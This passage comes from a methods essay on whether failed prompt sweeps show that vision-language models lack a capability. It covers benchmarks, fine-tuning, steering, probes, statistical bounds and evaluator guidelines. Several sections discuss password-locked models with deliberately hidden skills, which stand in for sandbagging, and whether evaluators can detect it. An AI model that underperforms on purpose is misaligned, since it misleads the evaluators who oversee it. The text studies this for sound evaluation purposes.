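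Scoring the two layouts of a scenario together would leave less room for luck. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, did this in GridToM, the earlier benchmark whose grid format Relay Chain extends. On questions about what a character believes, LLaVA-NeXT-Video got 53.2% of the TB versions and 42.8% of the FB versions right, rates that look like guessing, but it got both versions of the same scenario right only 0.8% of the time. With independent guesses at those rates, it would have got both right about 23% of the time. It must have given the same answer to both versions nearly every time, so that it was right on one and wrong on the other.

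A joint score would do the same for a₂. A model that released after the same half of the crossings in both layouts would get none of the success pairs fully right. Gemma-4's figures imply that it got at least 34 of the 100 pairs right, again assuming the full mix of scenarios.

### Gaps in the record

That assumption matters because Majumdar and colleagues don't state which scenarios the sweep used. They do report that no prompt moved Qwen2-VL beyond 30/100 on a₁. With the full mix, a model that always holds would score 44/144 = 30.6% on TB and 100% on FB, so the reported figures are consistent with the full mix and with TB being listed before FB. The held-out half has the same proportions and would give the same percentages from half as many scenarios. If the sweep used only success scenarios, the case for Gemma-4 would be even stronger, because it would have released after 70% of the crossings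 in view and 14% of those out of view.

In one check on a different selection of 148 held-out scenarios, Majumdar and colleagues reversed the action question by asking whether the protagonist should *not* release. With the original wording, Qwen2-VL's accuracy over all protagonists was 86.5 points higher on TB than on FB. A model that always holds the lever is *less* accurate on TB, so Qwen2-VL can't have been behaving as it did in the unprompted results above. Either the scenarios or the set-up must have differed, and a reader can't tell which of the two versions the sweep resembles.

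The maximum response length is also missing, so it is unclear whether V4 and V6 ever made the models reason. Without a neutral prefix for comparison, it is also unclear whether Gemma-4 changed its answers on a₂ because of the numbers in V2 or because any extra paragraph would have disrupted its tendency to hold. There is no second task on which these prompts are known to help these models.

Majumdar and colleagues describe their pre-registration in an appendix. They fixed the criterion, the twelve variants, the four models and the protagonist conditions before collecting data. They give no registry, date or link, so nobody else can check whether the sign of the gap was part of the plan. They do print all twelve prompts in full, which many studies don't, and plan to release the code and scenarios. The four-way accuracies for the five passing cells would resolve most of the doubts about those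 cells.

### A prompt missing from the sweep

None of the twelve prompts asks the model about the player's view first and then reminds it of its answer. This approach worked well on text in *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which Majumdar and colleagues cite. Its stories are two sentences long. In one, a shopper picks up a can of crisps and walks to the till, unaware that the crisps have gone mouldy. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the person was aware of the problem in 95.6% of 1,147 stories, but correctly predicted what the person would do in only 49.5%.

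When Gu and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of the first question and its own answer by including both in the prompt, its prediction accuracy rose to 82.8%. A general instruction to think step by step raised it only to 62.8%. Llama-3.1-405B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 89.5% with the reminder and fell slightly with the step-by-step instruction. The reminder helped less when the models had to judge whether the person's behaviour was reasonable (GPT-4o reached 42.2%). In the reminder, the tester gives no information about the right answer but does signal that the person's knowledge is relevant.

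On Relay Chain, a reminder based on the belief question would often state that a distant lever-holder had seen the crossing. The knowledge question is far more promising. Asked about a₁, InternVL2.5 answered that the player could tell what had happened in 99% of the scenarios with a crossing in view and 11% of those with a crossing out of view. Without a crossing, it gave that answer in none of the scenarios with a nearby lever and 7% of those with a distant one (assuming its wrong answers were readable).

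Some of these answers are wrong, since a nearby player can also tell that nobody has crossed. But they nearly match the correct answers to the action question. Someone who released the lever whenever InternVL2.5 answered "yes" to the knowledge question would act correctly in 89% to 100% of scenarios of each kind. When asked the action question directly, the model always held.

A tester would need to try this on new scenarios, because the question was chosen from the published scores. If InternVL2.5 still never released the lever when its own "yes" was in the prompt, that would be better evidence of a routing failure than any of the twelve variants can provide.

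## Testing a failed sweep against fine-tuning, steering and outside tools

Suppose all twelve prompts in the life-jacket sweep fail, and the model answers "yes" to every photograph. The vision encoder may not have preserved the evidence that a jacket is missing. The counts may be in the hidden states without affecting the answer, or the model may never have learned to get from the counts to an answer. The answer format may be hiding a correct judgement, or training may have led the model to underperform in tests. Each of these causes would produce the same "yes" answers, so a thirteenth failed prompt would hardly help the tester tell them apart.

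Fine-tuning, steering, outside tools and a different way of scoring can help to tell these causes apart.

| Cause of the failure | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Information not encoded | Probes at several positions, with a blank-image control, and fine-tuning with the vision encoder frozen | Both stay near chance on new images |
| Encoded but unused | Steering or highlighting that doesn't contain the answer | Answers improve on new images, and random directions or regions don't help |
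| Usable only after training | Fine-tuning on growing numbers of examples | Accuracy climbs slowly, mostly on images like the training ones |
| Blocked by the output format | Option likelihoods, a higher token limit, another answer format | Accuracy rises with the same question and weights |
| Deliberately withheld | Fine-tuning on a few correct answers to another task with the same suspicious weakness | Accuracy also jumps on the original task |

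The rows overlap because a model can have a format problem and a perception problem at once. Output format is a sensible first check because rescoring takes almost no effort.

### Models with a known hidden skill

When a VLM fails a sweep, nobody knows for certain whether it has the skill, so natural failures can't show which of these tests to trust. Researchers have avoided this problem by deliberately hiding a skill in a model. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained text models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. For mathematics, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on its own solutions to problems with the password, and on solutions from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model, to problems without it.

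Without the password, the locked model solved about 3% of the problems. Up to ten solved examples in the prompt didn't help, and neither did two simple jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's training). Among guessed passwords, only near copies of the real one worked. A tester with only these prompts would have concluded that the model was very bad at mathematics. Fine-tuning on 512 correct solutions, again without the password, brought it to about 45%, roughly its score with the password.

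Far fewer examples were often enough. On tasks with long answers, such as mathematics and programming, a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a letter contains much less information than a worked solution. The answer in most VLM tests is a number or a "yes", so if fine-tuning on ten such answers changes nothing, that is little evidence that the model lacks the capability.

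The quality of the examples matters too. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often stayed far below their real ability.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade answers. In one version, the model went through 50 rounds of answering 640 problems and then training on 64 of its best answers. This recovered most of the hidden programming skill, as long as the locked model still got some problems right. It worked less well in mathematics, where the model imitating Pythia-1B produced too few correct solutions to learn from.

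*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared more methods and added a second kind of locked model, trained to disrupt the internal states behind the skill when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden skill in both kinds of model, while steering did not. On programming, only fine-tuning recovered it in the second kind. Combining methods tended to help. So a failed steering test is weak evidence that a skill is missing, even after a failed prompt sweep.

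Both studies used text models with artificially hidden skills, which may be easier to recover than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their training made the strong behaviour unusually prominent, and that a password is a much simpler switch than whatever keeps a natural skill from showing. In a toy experiment, very small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. We can't tell from either study how many examples a VLM would need before it expressed a count it already encodes. A closer test would use a VLM trained to count correctly only when a coloured square appears in the corner of the picture.

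The locked models also stand in for models that deliberately underperform, which evaluators call sandbagging. Prompting alone may not rule out sandbagging, because a model that does badly in tests may do badly under every prompt that looks like a test. Fine-tuning on correct answers doesn't depend on finding the right wording. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not model developers who actively try to defeat fine-tuning, so a failed fine-tuning attempt doesn't rule out sandbagging either. The VLM studies described here don't require this explanation, since poor counting and a preference for familiar answers have simpler ones.

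### Training on questions about documents

In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) probed a VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and then fine-tuned it. They gave it yes/no questions about colours and shapes, printed words, page layout and charts, keeping only questions that the 3-billion-parameter version had got wrong. They then trained different groups of the model's 64 language-model layers, with the vision encoder and projection frozen. The table gives percent accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

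| Task | Answers before training | Best probe before training | Answers, upper layers trained | Answers, middle layers trained | Answers, all layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 67.96 | 92.78 | 68.60 | 93.17 | 92.29 |
| Words | 54.43 | 79.84 | 54.42 | 70.00 | 68.06 |
| Page layout | 66.50 | 92.89 | 67.70 | 82.87 | 83.42 |
| Charts | 63.34 | 70.48 | 63.30 | 66.36 | 66.54 |

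Training all layers brought the written answers for colours and shapes to about the level of the original probe. It added only 3 points for charts, where the probe had found little. These results are consistent with training mostly connecting the answers to information the network already encoded, but there were only four tasks, and charts may simply be harder.

Kawasaki and colleagues used only one prompt, which asked for "1" or "0", so the answer format could have caused part of the original gap. But training the upper layers also retrained the last step that turns hidden states into tokens, and accuracy hardly changed. If the model had only needed to learn the answer code, this training should have helped. The problem was probably earlier in the network, unless the learning rate was too low for the upper layers.

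In a single training run, training the middle layers beat training all of them on two of the four tasks and lost slightly on the others, though Kawasaki and colleagues conclude that it is consistently better. Training the lower and middle layers one after the other did better, reaching 88.31% on page layout, but the best order varied with the task. They compared ten arrangements, so the best one for each task probably looks somewhat better than it is.

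The experiment is a poor test of latent capability because the model trained so much that it could have learned many new abilities. The training sets had about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples, and the model went through them ten times.

### Making a model follow the picture

*Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares an instruction, steering and fine-tuning on the same six VLMs. Each image contradicts common knowledge, for example by showing the Eiffel Tower in a desert. The model gets the same question twice, once with "Consider only the image" and once with "Ignore the image". A pair counts as correct only if the model gives the depicted answer a higher probability than the usual one after the first instruction and a lower probability after the second instruction.

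With the instructions alone, the models got 14.7% of pairs right on average. They were right 45.7% of the time when told to use the image and 68.9% when told to ignore it. A model that disregarded the instruction would be right on exactly one of the two, so its accuracies would add up to 100%. Here they add up to 114.6%. With *b* for the share of pairs with both answers right and *n* for the share with neither right,

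45.7 + 68.9 = 100 + *b* − *n*.

Since *b* is 14.7, *n* is about 0.1. The instruction therefore changed the models' preferred answer in the right direction in about 15% of pairs, almost never changed it in the wrong direction, and left it unchanged in the other 85%.

Fine-tuning on 1,136 examples raised the score to 52.7%. For steering, Li and colleagues learned a unit vector *u* for each model and replaced the part of the hidden state that lies along it with a fixed number:

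*h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u* + *cu*.

One value of *c* steers the model towards the image and another steers it towards prior knowledge. This steering reached 37.7% on the original models with no instruction in the prompt, compared with 5.9% for random vectors.

Li and colleagues found that the visual information was already present in the three models they checked. They trained a decoder on ordinary photographs to redraw an image from the final hidden states at the image positions, then used it on images of animals with the wrong number of legs. People who looked at the redrawn animals saw the unusual number in 93.4% to 97.8% of cases. The decoder had never trained on such animals, so it is unlikely to have invented the extra legs.

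All the examples for fine-tuning and steering came from one category of question, mainly about what surrounds or characterises an object. The models also improved on colour and size, which that training did not cover. A question about the Eiffel Tower's surroundings can't teach a model what colour an oddly coloured watermelon is, so the models must already have had that information. The result is good evidence of latent perception. It is weaker evidence of a latent ability to ignore a picture on request, because training may have taught the models how to follow the instruction.

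Counting improved less, rising from 2.8% but staying below colour, and performance on questions about which of two objects is heavier barely improved. The models had to complete a sentence immediately, with no room to count or reason. Li and colleagues also tried only one wording of each instruction.

*Grounding on Request* (2026) also trains VLMs to follow whichever source the user chooses, and it extends the edited-image check to both sources. The answer should change to match edits to the requested source and stay the same when the other source is edited. A model that had only learned to prefer unusual answers would fail the second part.

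### When steering changes the wrong thing

Li and colleagues' success doesn't show that steering is a reliable test in general. Their vectors came from fine-tuned models and more than a thousand labelled examples, and few testers will have either. Steering also failed on Relay Chain, where even steering along the direction for the action didn't change one lever-holder's answers.

Adding a direction to a model's hidden states can have a strong internal effect that doesn't show up in the output. *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes adding an object's direction while a model processed different pictures. The object's logit rose most with a plain white image, yet the model still didn't mention the object. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that checks words against the picture, but that explanation is speculative.

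It also helps to test a direction under more than one prompt, since wording can change what a probe finds. *TRAPSBench* (2026) covers questions that a video can't answer, where the model should decline to guess. The paper derived its direction for these cases from Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states under a general question-answering prompt, but steering along it also changed the model's behaviour under the benchmark's different prompt. This suggests that the direction didn't just reflect the first prompt's wording.

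### Giving unfamiliar shapes a name

Sometimes training shows why the prompts failed. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed models a marked object in one image and asked which of four objects in a second image matched it. Chain-of-thought raised Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 54.1% to 97.3% for familiar shapes like stars and circles, but made no useful difference for computer-generated squiggles. It lowered the larger Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%, because the model wrote false descriptions and reasoned from them.

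Unusually, their probe needed no training. For each layer, it compared the hidden states of the marked object with those of the four candidates and picked the most similar candidate. It could not have learned the task from labels, although choosing the best layer afterwards makes its results look slightly better than they should.

Shahgir and colleagues then fine-tuned the models in two ways. In one, they taught the models a name for each squiggle, using single images without any matching. In the other, they trained the models on 1,000 image pairs from the matching task and tested them on new squiggles. The table gives percent accuracy on squiggles, where guessing scores 25%.

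| Method | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Chain-of-thought | 27.3 | 32.3 |
| Comparing hidden states | 74.2 | 91.7 |
| After learning random strings as names | 62.8 | 65.1 |
| After learning people's names | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| After learning names of ordinary objects | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| After training on the matching task | 98.7 | 98.7 |

After learning the names, a model could reason that the marked object is a "brick" and therefore matches option D. The models already matched stars and circles by name, but they had lacked a word for the squiggle. No ordinary prompt could supply that word unless it also taught the model which squiggle the word belonged to.

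Training on the matching task worked better and did not depend on names. After training only on squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B improved from 36.8% to 99.0% on simple mazes and from 24.0% to 62.8% on the most complex ones. It also improved from 41.1% to 60.4% on faces it couldn't name. The gain was much smaller, from 32.4% to 38.1%, on parts of real objects that have no common name, such as the joint between two tubes of a bicycle frame. The hidden-state comparison scored 60.2% on those parts.

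Shahgir and colleagues describe this training as eliciting genuine visual reasoning. The transfer to mazes shows that the models had not just memorised squiggles, but the 1,000 examples could have taught them a general method of comparing shapes, which would also transfer. The untrained probe shows that the features needed for such a comparison already existed, but it doesn't show that the models already had a way to compare them.

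### Revealing a skill or teaching it

The main objection to using fine-tuning as an elicitation test is that a model that answers correctly only after seeing a thousand solved cases may have learned the skill from those cases. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the training method doesn't settle whether a skill was elicited or created. Training on good demonstrations can pass on behaviour that the model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning took six image models beyond their original abilities on one of its measures. Sometimes the gain appeared during training and faded later, so testing only the finished model could miss it.

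Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. They do not count a prompt as reasonable if it supplies the capability, as a French–English dictionary would for translation. Under this definition, a model does not yet possess a skill that needs fine-tuning. A developer who worries about what users could do with public weights will still want to know about that skill.

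A tester looking for evidence that training revealed a skill rather than taught it can start with only a few examples. If training on 16 photographs of boats raises accuracy on new photographs from 50% to 85%, it can hardly have taught the model to see people and life jackets. It could have taught the model what the question means, or that "no" is an acceptable answer, but prompts that state the rule and have balanced answers should already have dealt with those problems.

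Another control is to train on one task and test on a different one. Greenblatt and colleagues locked a model on both programming and mathematics, then trained it on correct answers to only one of them. Its performance on the other also recovered, even when each had its own password. Programming solutions don't contain the method for a geometry problem, so the training probably didn't teach the model the skill. But training on a subject that had never been locked didn't work very well. For a VLM, the tester might train on counting cups and saucers, which poses the same difficulty, and then test on people and life jackets. Training on captions might change nothing even if the model has the skill.

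Transfer to new questions also helps to distinguish better use of the picture from better answer formatting. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that were correct and properly formatted. The paper acknowledges that formatting may explain part of the gain on familiar questions, so it relies on 200 questions from other sources, where part of the gain remained.

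Fine-tuning on wrong answers is also a useful control. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on poor solutions from the weak model, and accuracy rose slightly in two of the four tasks, although the solutions contained little to learn from. The effect was too small to explain their main results. In a VLM test, fine-tuning on shuffled labels would show how much improvement comes from the training process and the answer format alone.

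The tester can also give the same training to a model that lacks the skill, for example one whose probe does no better than a blank-image probe. If 16 examples raise the first model to 85% and leave the second at 52%, the examples were not enough to teach the task from scratch. The second model might learn more slowly in general, though, so the tester should also check that both models learn an unrelated task at about the same speed.

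Finally, the tester can plot accuracy against the number of examples. A sharp rise after a handful suggests that the skill was already there, and a slow climb suggests learning. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal measure for this distinction. It adds up how many bits of surprise each correct answer causes as the model works through the training examples, and subtracts the bits the finished model would still need:

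excess = Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ | xᵢ) − Σᵢ −log₂ p_final(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Here pᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the first *i* − 1 examples, *x*ᵢ is the next question and *y*ᵢ its correct answer. For example, suppose a model's loss on each of 100 yes/no questions is 1 bit while it is guessing and 0.2 bits once it has improved. If it improves after four questions, its excess is 4 + 96 × 0.2 − 20 = 3.2 bits. If it improves evenly over all 100, its excess is about 60 − 20 = 40 bits. The model ends up equally good in both cases, but in the first it took very little information from the labels.

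A low figure doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, because a simple new rule, such as swapping "yes" and "no", also takes few bits to learn. A slow climb doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the skill either, because the locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice answers to recover a skill they certainly had. These controls are therefore most convincing together, particularly when a few examples lead to a sharp rise that carries over to a different task and a model without the skill shows no such rise.

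### Handing part of the task to a tool

An outside tool can show, without any training, which part of a task fails. For the life-jacket question, an object detector could supply the two counts and the model could compare them. Or the model could write down the counts and a program could compare them, as in Extract–Solve. If the model succeeds with the detector's counts but fails with its own, the problem is counting. If the program succeeds with the model's counts, the model can count but doesn't turn the counts into the right answer.

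A tool that enlarges part of the picture is a more delicate test because it adds no labels or numbers. If the model answers correctly when the stern of the boat is shown at twice the size, the jackets were probably too small for the vision encoder at the original resolution. If the tester chooses the region, the crop reveals where to look, but if the model chooses it, a correct answer also shows that the model can find the relevant part of the picture.

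Tools can raise performance well beyond what fine-tuning shows, and Greenblatt and colleagues list such gains among the things fine-tuning tests don't measure. A developer who plans to release a VLM with a detector should test the two together.

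## What a failed sweep allows one to claim

If all twelve of a tester's prompts fail, that result alone supports only the claim that these prompts did not work on this model. It does not show that vision-language models cannot do the task. The table lists five possible claims from weakest to strongest. Each needs the evidence beside it and the evidence for all the claims above it.

| Claim | Further evidence |
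|---|---|
| These prompts failed on these models | Complete, readable answers, sound scoring, and a criterion that a good prompt could have met |
| No prompt of these kinds works | Many wordings of each kind, another task on which each kind does help the model, and results precise enough to exclude a useful gain |
| Prompting cannot elicit it | Automatic prompt searches, longer reasoning, many more examples, and attempts by other people |
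| The model lacks the capability | Failures with fine-tuning, tools and other answer formats |
| The architecture lacks it | Failures by models of the same design at several sizes, after training on the task itself |

Even the weakest claim is uninformative if no prompt could have passed. A model that answers "yes" to every photograph is already right about every boat with enough life jackets, so no prompt can raise its score on those boats. If the criterion requires a gain of 10 points in both conditions, as the registration template does, this model will fail with any prompt. For such a model, the tester should require the gain only on the boats with too few jackets and set a minimum score for the others.

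*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes the kind of evidence needed to blame a failure on a model's architecture. Other researchers had trained nine convolutional networks, an older kind of image network, on abstract visual puzzles. The networks learned many of the puzzles but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Because they had trained on that task, a missing hint can't explain the failure. VLM studies rarely provide such evidence, and training sometimes shows that the architecture was not the obstacle. Qwen3-VL-2B matched 29% of unfamiliar squiggles correctly when asked directly and 98.7% after Shahgir and colleagues trained it on matching.

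Writers can easily slip from one claim to a stronger one. Majumdar and colleagues say in their limitations section that they don't claim their result holds for models with 40 billion parameters or more, or for real-world video. But in their conclusion they write about "current VLMs" and call the failure structural. Even if the five cells that passed had failed, their sweep would have shown only that these prompts failed on four models with at most 8 billion parameters.

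### How much a failure should change one's mind

Let *p* be the probability, before the sweep, that some prompt would work, leaving aside prompts that give away the answer. Let *s* be the probability that the sweep would find a success if such a prompt exists. If the sweep never reports a false success, then after a failure

P(some prompt works | sweep failed) = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

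With *p* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6, this probability is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 29%. The failure should lower the tester's confidence that a working prompt exists, but one is still quite possible. The table gives the same probability for other starting points.

| Probability before the sweep | Sweep would find it 20% of the time | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 9% | 2% |
| 50% | 44% | 29% | 9% |
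| 80% | 76% | 62% | 29% |

When a weak sweep fails, that is only weak evidence that no working prompt exists. Suppose someone is 80% confident that one exists because a probe decoded the right answers. If the sweep would find a working prompt 60% of the time when there is one, they should still be about 62% confident after it fails.

Estimating *s* is hard, so it helps to split it into two factors, the chance that the set-up would register a success and the chance that the list contains a working prompt if one exists. If these are 0.8 and 0.75, *s* is 0.6. A positive control tests the first factor. If written reasoning improves the model's score on the card task as expected, the parser, the token limit and the model files are probably in order, and the first factor rises towards 1. Then *s* is about 0.75, and the 29% drops to 20%. If the control fails, something in the set-up may be broken,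 so the first factor falls towards zero and the probability returns to near 50%.

The control provides little evidence about the second factor, because a list with a prompt that helps with cards may not contain the right one for life jackets. Planted capabilities are more useful, because the tester knows that the skill exists. If the same kinds of prompt brought out the planted skill in 12 of 20 models, *s* would be about 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. The probability that a working prompt exists would then be between 16% and 39%. Natural skills may differ from planted ones, so the true range is wider.

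Trying a different method can add more evidence than trying extra prompts. If the question is whether the model has the capability at all, the same calculation applies to each test in turn. Suppose fine-tuning on a few examples would reveal the capability 80% of the time if the model had it. If fine-tuning doesn't reveal it, the probability that the model has the capability falls from 29% to about 7%. This assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both used images too small to show a life jacket, the second failure adds no evidence.

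### Zero successes in eleven prompts

One can also ask what share of all prompts might work. If that share is *q* and the tester draws *n* prompts at random, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The largest *q* that still gives this result a 5% chance is

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Majumdar and colleagues added 11 prefixes to their baseline, and for *n* = 11, *q* is about 24%. Eleven failures on one model would be compatible with nearly a quarter of all prompts working. It would take 59 failures to lower *q* to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. Even 1% is not reassuring against a determined user, who would need about a hundred random attempts on average to find a prompt that works.

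Hand-written prompts are not a random sample, though, and it isn't clear what population they would represent. They also tend to resemble one another. If the eleven prompts belong to four families, and all the prompts in a family succeed or fail together, the tester effectively has four results and the limit is 53%. But people write prompts they expect to work, so eleven good attempts may be more informative than eleven random ones. The 24% is therefore best treated as a rough indication of how little eleven failures establish.

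The calculation also assumes that every working prompt passes the test. With 72 photographs per condition and a criterion of 44 correct in each, a prompt that raises true accuracy to 70% passes about nine times in ten, which moves the limit from 24% to about 26%. A prompt that raises it to 60% passes about one time in five. Even if every prompt raised accuracy to 60%, eleven failures would not be surprising, so they set no limit on how many prompts work that well.

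### What "no significant gain" leaves open

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. An equivalence bound gives the largest gain that the data do not exclude.

For example, a scaffold and the plain question might give different results on 75 of 250 photographs, with only the scaffold right on 40 and only the plain question right on 35. The gain is 5/250, or 2 points. With *d* for the share of photographs on which the two differ and *g* for the gain, the standard error is

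√[(*d* − *g*²) / n] = √[(0.30 − 0.0004) / 250] ≈ 3.5 points.

The one-sided 95% upper bound is 2 + 1.645 × 3.5, or about 7.8 points. If the tester registered 10 points beforehand as the smallest gain that matters, this result rules out a gain that large.

In a smaller test of 72 photographs, the model might answer 12 correctly only with the scaffold and 10 correctly only with the plain question. The gain is then 2.8 points, with an upper bound of about 13.5, so a gain of 10 points is still possible. A paper would report both results as "no significant gain", but only the larger test rules out a gain big enough to matter.

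If the tester tries several prompts, they can compute this bound for each and report the highest. This needs no correction for multiple tests, unlike a claim that at least one prompt works. If some prompt has a true gain of 10 points or more, its own bound will fall below 10 at most 5% of the time, and the other prompts' bounds can only raise the reported figure. Every prompt must be tested on enough photographs, however.

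Majumdar and colleagues give an upper bound on the improvement from steering, but not from their prompts. Although they call the lack of effect on the action question "statistically tight", the 95% upper bound is 18.7 points, which does not rule out a gain large enough to matter. The bound for the belief question, where steering was supposed to work, is 22.9 points.

Most of the individual results were much closer to zero, and 95 of 108 showed no gain. Even a result of exactly zero doesn't rule out a small effect. Majumdar and colleagues compute their intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results. If steering changes none of 72 answers, every resample also shows no change, so the interval has zero width. But by the formula for *q*, steering could still change up to about 4% of such answers in the long run.

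### When does a model have a capability?

Better statistics can't settle whether a model "lacks" a capability if people disagree about what having it means. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' counting experiment, InternVL2-1B usually wrote the wrong count, although probes could recover the right one from its hidden states. People could accept these results and still disagree about whether the model can count to nine.

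Firestone distinguishes competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when prompted to express that knowledge. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in puppet shows they look longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control had hidden what they knew. Allowing for such constraints can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

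By this standard, InternVL2-1B should be given a test that doesn't depend on writing a number. The tester could ask it to pick the picture with more objects, or could compare the probabilities it assigns to the nine digits. Success on either test would suggest that the model can count but has trouble reporting the result. The probe also bypasses the usual response, as the puppet show does, but it learned what to look for from labelled counts, whereas infants look longer on their own.

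Firestone's distinction is most convincing when the constraint is clearly superficial, like clumsy hands. It is less clear whether to treat the step that turns InternVL2-1B's hidden states into words as a superficial constraint or as part of knowing how to count.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that, roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They also want to exclude success by coincidence. If a user tells a language model to always output 57 and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without showing that it can add. The account is attractive because it explains why a confusing prompt is poor evidence of inability, since the model may not have been trying to do the task, and why a prompt that leaks the answer is poor evidence of ability.

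Steering InternVL2-1B towards the true count doesn't show that it can count, because the experimenters had to supply that count, much as a user does when telling a model to output 57. But Harding and Sharadin allow a test to score a model's internal states instead of its output. By that standard, InternVL2-1B might be able to represent a count but not state it, so the tester has to decide beforehand which ability the test measures. Their account also needs a way to tell when a model is trying, and a sweep in which the model gives the same answer to everything gives little reason to think it was trying.

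A stricter view is that information is not a capability of the model if only an outside probe can read it. The image file contains the count too, and a good enough classifier could extract it from the pixels, but nobody would say that the file can count. A linear probe is a harder test, because the network has to arrange the information so that a simple classifier can read it. Even so, the model and the probe produce the count together. This view fits Harding and Sharadin's suggestion to regard a model with especially complex scaffolding as a new model.

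On the strict view, nobody has shown that InternVL2-1B can count to nine reliably. The main objection to this view is that anyone with the weights and a few hundred labelled pictures could train such a probe, so a safety evaluator who ignored it would underestimate what people can build with the model.

For a report on prompting, the strict view seems most useful, because readers will assume that a "capability" is something the model can do when they use it. The report should still state the probe result in a separate sentence, as a claim about what the model encodes. Readers worried about misuse of public weights can then draw the further conclusion themselves.

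### What evaluators require before trusting a low score

Safety evaluators have had to turn these questions into procedures, because a missed capability could be dangerous. The most detailed guidelines here are from METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. They cover agents that use tools to carry out long tasks, but METR suggests in the accompanying protocol that they could help with any evaluation that depends on what a model can do.

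The guidelines sort failures by how easily further work could fix them. Spurious failures, such as a refusal, a wrong output format, or a token limit that stops a run too early, have a simple, general fix and give no information about underlying ability. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs fall in between, because a fix for one task might cause problems on another. For example, a model might run out of tokens because it checks every step.

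The evaluator first works on a separate set of development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have addressed every major type of failure, or at least the top five if new types keep appearing. If a spurious failure still occurs in the final test, the evaluator must fix it and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success.

Counting a spurious failure as a success reverses the rule in the registration template, which counts unreadable answers as errors. Unreadable answers shouldn't help a tester's case, so they should count as errors when the tester wants to show that a prompt works and as successes when the tester wants to show that it fails. Reporting the score both ways solves this. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct reasoned before choosing cards in Dai and colleagues' test, it scored 48% with unparseable responses counted as errors and 95% with them counted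 as correct. That range is too wide to support a claim that the model fails at the remaining grids.

METR's description of spurious failures also fits many VLM results well. One sign is that the model repeats the same mistake, mostly in the same direction. Another is that an attentive person without special knowledge could spot and correct it. A model that never releases the lever, or that says "yes" to every boat, shows at least the first sign. Under METR's guidelines, that would be a reason to keep working on elicitation before recording a capability limit.

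Before anyone trusts the final score, METR asks the evaluators to do several further things:

- They run the whole procedure on a reference model whose results they can predict. METR also suggests trying it on a password-locked model.
- They read every test run that fell short of the best score and describe why it failed, so that a third party can check the transcripts.
- They investigate if excluding or rerunning tasks has lowered the score, which METR treats as evidence of gaming.
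- They declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough.

Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result. In March 2024, METR said it had not yet run a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as described, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

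In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute summarised its checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The checklist tells researchers to choose a proper baseline, run a pilot, prevent data leakage, fix egregious failures and exhaust the prompt techniques that could help, including chain-of-thought. The institute's researchers share negative results as well as positive ones, partly to avoid repeating each other's work. The institute also cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would have, which suggests how misleading a score without elicitation can be.

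The most recent guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which represents nine countries and the European Union. It recommends always scoring different models by the same criteria, but allows different prompts for each model when the aim is to find out what each can do. It warns that a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It also asks evaluators to document every change to a prompt and its effect. Interpreting results is outside its scope, so it doesn't specify how many failures justify which conclusion.

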